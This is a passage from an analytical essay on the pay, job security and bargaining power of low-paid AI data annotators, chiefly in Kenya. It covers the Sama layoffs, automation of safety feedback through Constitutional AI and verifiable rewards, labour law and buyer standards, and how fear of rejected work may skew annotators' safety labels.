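Sama's jobs had been the best evidence against the strong form of adverse incorporation, because even people who later left them earned more than the comparison group in the Nairobi trial. Vota, who in 2011 had promoted this kind of work as a way out of poverty, points out that these workers left one at a time, while Sama was hiring for a large contract. Nobody has measured what happens when 1,108 people with similar skills look for work in the same month.

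Entry-level staff in the trial stayed for an average of 25 months. At that rate, a workforce of 1,108 would normally lose about 44 people a month:

1,108 / 25 ≈ 44

The layoff therefore put about as many workers on the job market at once as would usually leave in two years. Some would have found work quickly, but employers who could hire 44 experienced labellers a month may not have needed the rest, or may have offered them lower pay.

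WeeTracker reports that Kenyan law requires an employer to pay severance of at least 15 days' wages for each completed year of service, and to give notice or pay in place of it. Someone who had worked at Sama for 25 months would be owed 30 days' severance, which would cover a short search for work but not a year of unemployment.

Mass layoffs of this kind also happen in rich countries. In 2025 TELUS's subsidiary in Barcelona laid off 2,062 people when its moderation contract with Meta ended. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that the main unions agreed a redundancy package, while a smaller one has asked a court to cancel the layoffs, which it considers retaliation. More than half of the workers had begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination. A vendor's dependence on one client is therefore dangerous for its workers anywhere,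 but how badly a layoff harms them depends on their savings, the redundancy terms and the support available to unemployed people.

Platform workers can lose their income with even less protection. In March 2024 Scale AI closed Remotasks to people in Kenya, and the news site Rest of World reported that the platform was also restricting access in several other countries, without a public explanation. Remotasks treated its workers as independent contractors, so it had no redundancy process to follow. A labeller's record of accepted tasks, built up over years, could become useless when the platform left.

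This is abjection in Ferguson's sense, at least for people who had organised their lives around the platform. For someone who did an hour of tasks after her main job, it meant losing a useful extra income. No study has followed the Kenyan workers to count how many were in each position.

### Which safety work still needs low-paid people

Developers can also stop buying a task altogether. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described a way to replace human comparisons of harmful answers. The researchers wrote a list of principles, and an AI model read pairs of answers and judged which one followed a principle better. The researchers then used those judgements to train the chatbot, much as they would have used an annotator's. People still compared answers for helpfulness.

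Given the request for help with reading a former partner's messages, an AI model that has the developer's guidelines can probably pick the refusal, and it can make such choices thousands of times an hour. This most threatens annotators doing what Coyne calls extension, because their job is to reproduce a judgement the designers have already written down. The model is a poorer substitute when the developer wants to learn something new, such as whether Kenyans would read an apparently harmless phrase as a threat.

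A second change is the use of rewards based on automatic checks. A program can test whether a model's code runs or its answer to a sum is correct, so nobody has to compare two answers. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained the reasoning of its R1 model largely in this way in 2025. But it still used reward models to score replies for helpfulness and harmlessness, because no simple test can show whether, for example, a reply to a suicidal teenager was good.

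Some of the remaining human work has also shifted to experts. For example, a developer needs a biologist to judge whether an answer would help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Many of these jobs aren't open to people in Nairobi, and a labeller who has only finished secondary school wouldn't qualify for them.

Low-paid people still do some of this work. The Kenyans whom Wilson and colleagues surveyed in December 2025 included moderators and people who checked users' preferences. In March 2026, *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler 2026) described Kenyan labellers as refining and moderating the outputs of AI tools, often for a few dollars a day. One of them, Michael Geoffrey Asia, had spent eight hours a day annotating pornography frame by frame for an AI data company. Such labels could train a safety filter, but they have other uses, and Koebler does not say what Asia's labels were for.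 Sama's plan to continue with "model evaluation" was also vague.

Reviewing harmful material and judging chatbot answers probably both survived as low-paid work into 2026, though neither the Kenyan survey nor Koebler's article shows how much of that work was safety training. There is even less evidence about red-teaming, since nobody has published where the low-paid red-teamers are or how many remain.

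Automation complicates the case for better terms. If an annotator's pay rises, a developer may replace her with a model instead of a cheaper annotator abroad. But low pay doesn't protect her job for long either, because the cost of using AI models keeps falling. A worker who can expect her task to disappear has more reason to want savings, severance and a reference.

### How much workers can ask for before the work moves

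Suppose a developer needs 200,000 hours of labelling over two years and pays a Nairobi vendor $10 an hour. A vendor in another country charges the same, but switching would cost the developer $100,000 in training, testing and delays. Per hour of work, that is:

$100,000 / 200,000 = $0.50

The Nairobi vendor can therefore raise its price by up to 50 cents before the developer would save money by leaving. If all of that reached a worker on $2 an hour, she would get a 25% pay rise. But if the other vendor charged $9.50, the Nairobi vendor could raise pay only by giving up some profit or doing better work.

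If workers in both places win the same pay increase, the developer saves nothing by moving. This is the main reason to organise across vendors and countries. It also suggests that the workers with the most power on their own are those whose skills are hard to find elsewhere. Vendors anywhere can find people to compare answers in English, but a developer that needs Amharic speakers has fewer places to move the work.

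Work does move between countries. In 2025 *The Guardian* reported that a contractor was moderating Meta's content from Accra, Ghana, and that workers there were preparing lawsuits over complaints similar to those in Kenya. The Kenyan lawsuits may have contributed to the move, but they did not prevent a similar dispute in Ghana.

In other cases, pressure raised pay and the work stayed, at least for a time. American raters working on Google's models through Appen won a large raise in 2023, and Sama raised its base pay to a living wage within months of researchers questioning its pay. Both raises were small compared with what the clients were paying or could afford, which fits the calculation above.

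Kenyan workers have formed two organisations to apply this kind of pressure. More than 150 content moderators for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI founded the African Content Moderators Union in May 2023, with help from Kenya's communications workers' union, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The union has since helped map vendors and their clients across Africa. This helps workers identify the companies they need to bargain with, but it falls far short of a pay agreement.

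The Data Labelers Association is more relevant to safety feedback because its members are annotators. Asia, its secretary general, told Koebler that the association wants better pay, mental health services and benefits, and an end to harsh confidentiality agreements. In February 2026, it held one of its largest events, a membership drive in a Nairobi park.

If the association won looser confidentiality rules, buyers would be less likely to leave than if it won a large pay rise, because a developer loses little by letting a worker name her past jobs. Being able to name them would also help her after a layoff. A pay rise at one vendor is worth more to its workers while it lasts, but a buyer can more easily avoid it by leaving the vendor.

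### Laws and buyers' promises

A final ruling that Meta employed the moderators would change the terms for more people than any single pay deal would. Other foreign clients would have to consider that they might owe Kenyan workers notice, safe conditions or compensation. Some would probably press their vendors to treat workers better. Others might move the work to a country where they thought a similar ruling was unlikely.

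Kenya's government seems more worried about buyers leaving. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, argues that the government's desire for outsourcing jobs has led it, in effect, to take Meta's side. A bill introduced in Kenya's Senate in 2024 proposed making the outsourcing firm, not its client, responsible for workers' claims. Such a law might keep some buyers in the country, but it would do so by removing the liability that gives them a reason to care about workers' terms. The proposal looks especially weak after Sama's liquidation, because workers would have to bring their claims against the company most likely to have run out of money. In November 2026 The Oversight Lab was still campaigning for rules that would hold clients responsible.

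The government's fear of losing buyers is reasonable. For a Nairobi graduate with no other offer, a badly paid labelling job may be much better than a well-regulated one in Ghana. But weak regulation doesn't oblige buyers to stay, even if it may attract them. Meta ended its contract with Sama in 2026, when no court had yet held it liable for anything in the moderators' suits.

International rules could reduce the incentive to move. In June 2025 the members of the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, decided to prepare a binding convention on platform work, and planned the final vote for June 2026. The draft covered pay, automated management and account closures. But a convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and normally takes effect a year after the second ratification. On that timetable, one adopted in June 2026 could not have been in force by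 December. The convention would also help annotators on platforms more than employees of outsourcing companies, whom labour law usually protects already, at least formally.

Buyers can act without waiting for governments. Meta says it obliges its contractors to pay above the industry standard in each market, according to the Associated Press. But where most vendors pay less than a living wage, a contractor could meet this requirement and still pay too little to live on. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large developers, sets a stricter standard in its guidelines, asking buyers to pay at least the local living wage. The guidelines are voluntary, however, and a buyer that follows them has to check that its money reaches the workers.

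A living-wage standard improves the terms most reliably if the buyer applies it in every country and pays the vendor enough to meet it. If the buyer demands higher wages but still gives the contract to the cheapest bidder, vendors have a reason to hide unpaid hours. None of these pay standards would have helped the 1,108 people at Sama much in April 2026, who needed a longer notice period or a contract that made Meta contribute to severance when it left.

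### Whether insecure pay spoils the labels

Developers may have a more selfish reason to improve annotators' terms. Annotators who fear that the client will refuse to pay for an answer it dislikes may stop giving their own opinion and guess what the client wants to hear.

Suppose a platform pays 10 cents for each comparison the client approves. An annotator believes that answer A is safer, but thinks there is a 70% chance that the client prefers B. Her expected pay is:

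choosing A: 0.30 × 10 = 3 cents

choosing B: 0.70 × 10 = 7 cents

A worker who answers honestly loses 4 cents, more than half of what she could expect to earn. She would lose nothing by being honest if the platform paid her for every careful answer.

Fear of rejection could also make bad data look good. Suppose 40 out of 100 annotators privately think an answer would help a stalker, but all 100 expect the client to find it acceptable. If they all give the label they expect the client to want, the developer sees perfect agreement and learns nothing about the danger that 40 of them noticed. A quality check based on agreement would give the data the highest score.

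There is some evidence that dependence makes workers obedient. For *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), Miceli and Posada analysed 210 sets of instructions for data work and interviewed 55 workers, managers and clients in Latin America. They found that the instructions imposed the clients' view of the world, and that workers obeyed them because their conditions were precarious and they depended on the income. They didn't measure how many labels would have been different if the workers had felt secure.

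Higher pay may not solve the problem by itself. In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), Mason and Watts varied what they paid people on Mechanical Turk for sorting images and solving word puzzles. Higher-paid workers did more tasks but weren't more accurate. These tasks had correct answers and carried little risk of an unfair rejection, so the experiment provides little evidence about how fear affects workers' answers. Still, it suggests that a developer who wants honest labels should first guarantee payment for careful work and give annotators a safe way to disagree.

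A developer's interest in honest labels depends on why it hires annotators. If it wants them to apply its own judgement to more data, a worker who anxiously works out what the client would say is doing the job well. The developer has a much stronger selfish reason to give workers economic security when it wants evidence of harms its own staff would miss. An annotator in Nairobi may recognise a threat that nobody in San Francisco would, but she has little reason to report it if the client can call her answer a mistake and refuse to pay her the 10 cents.
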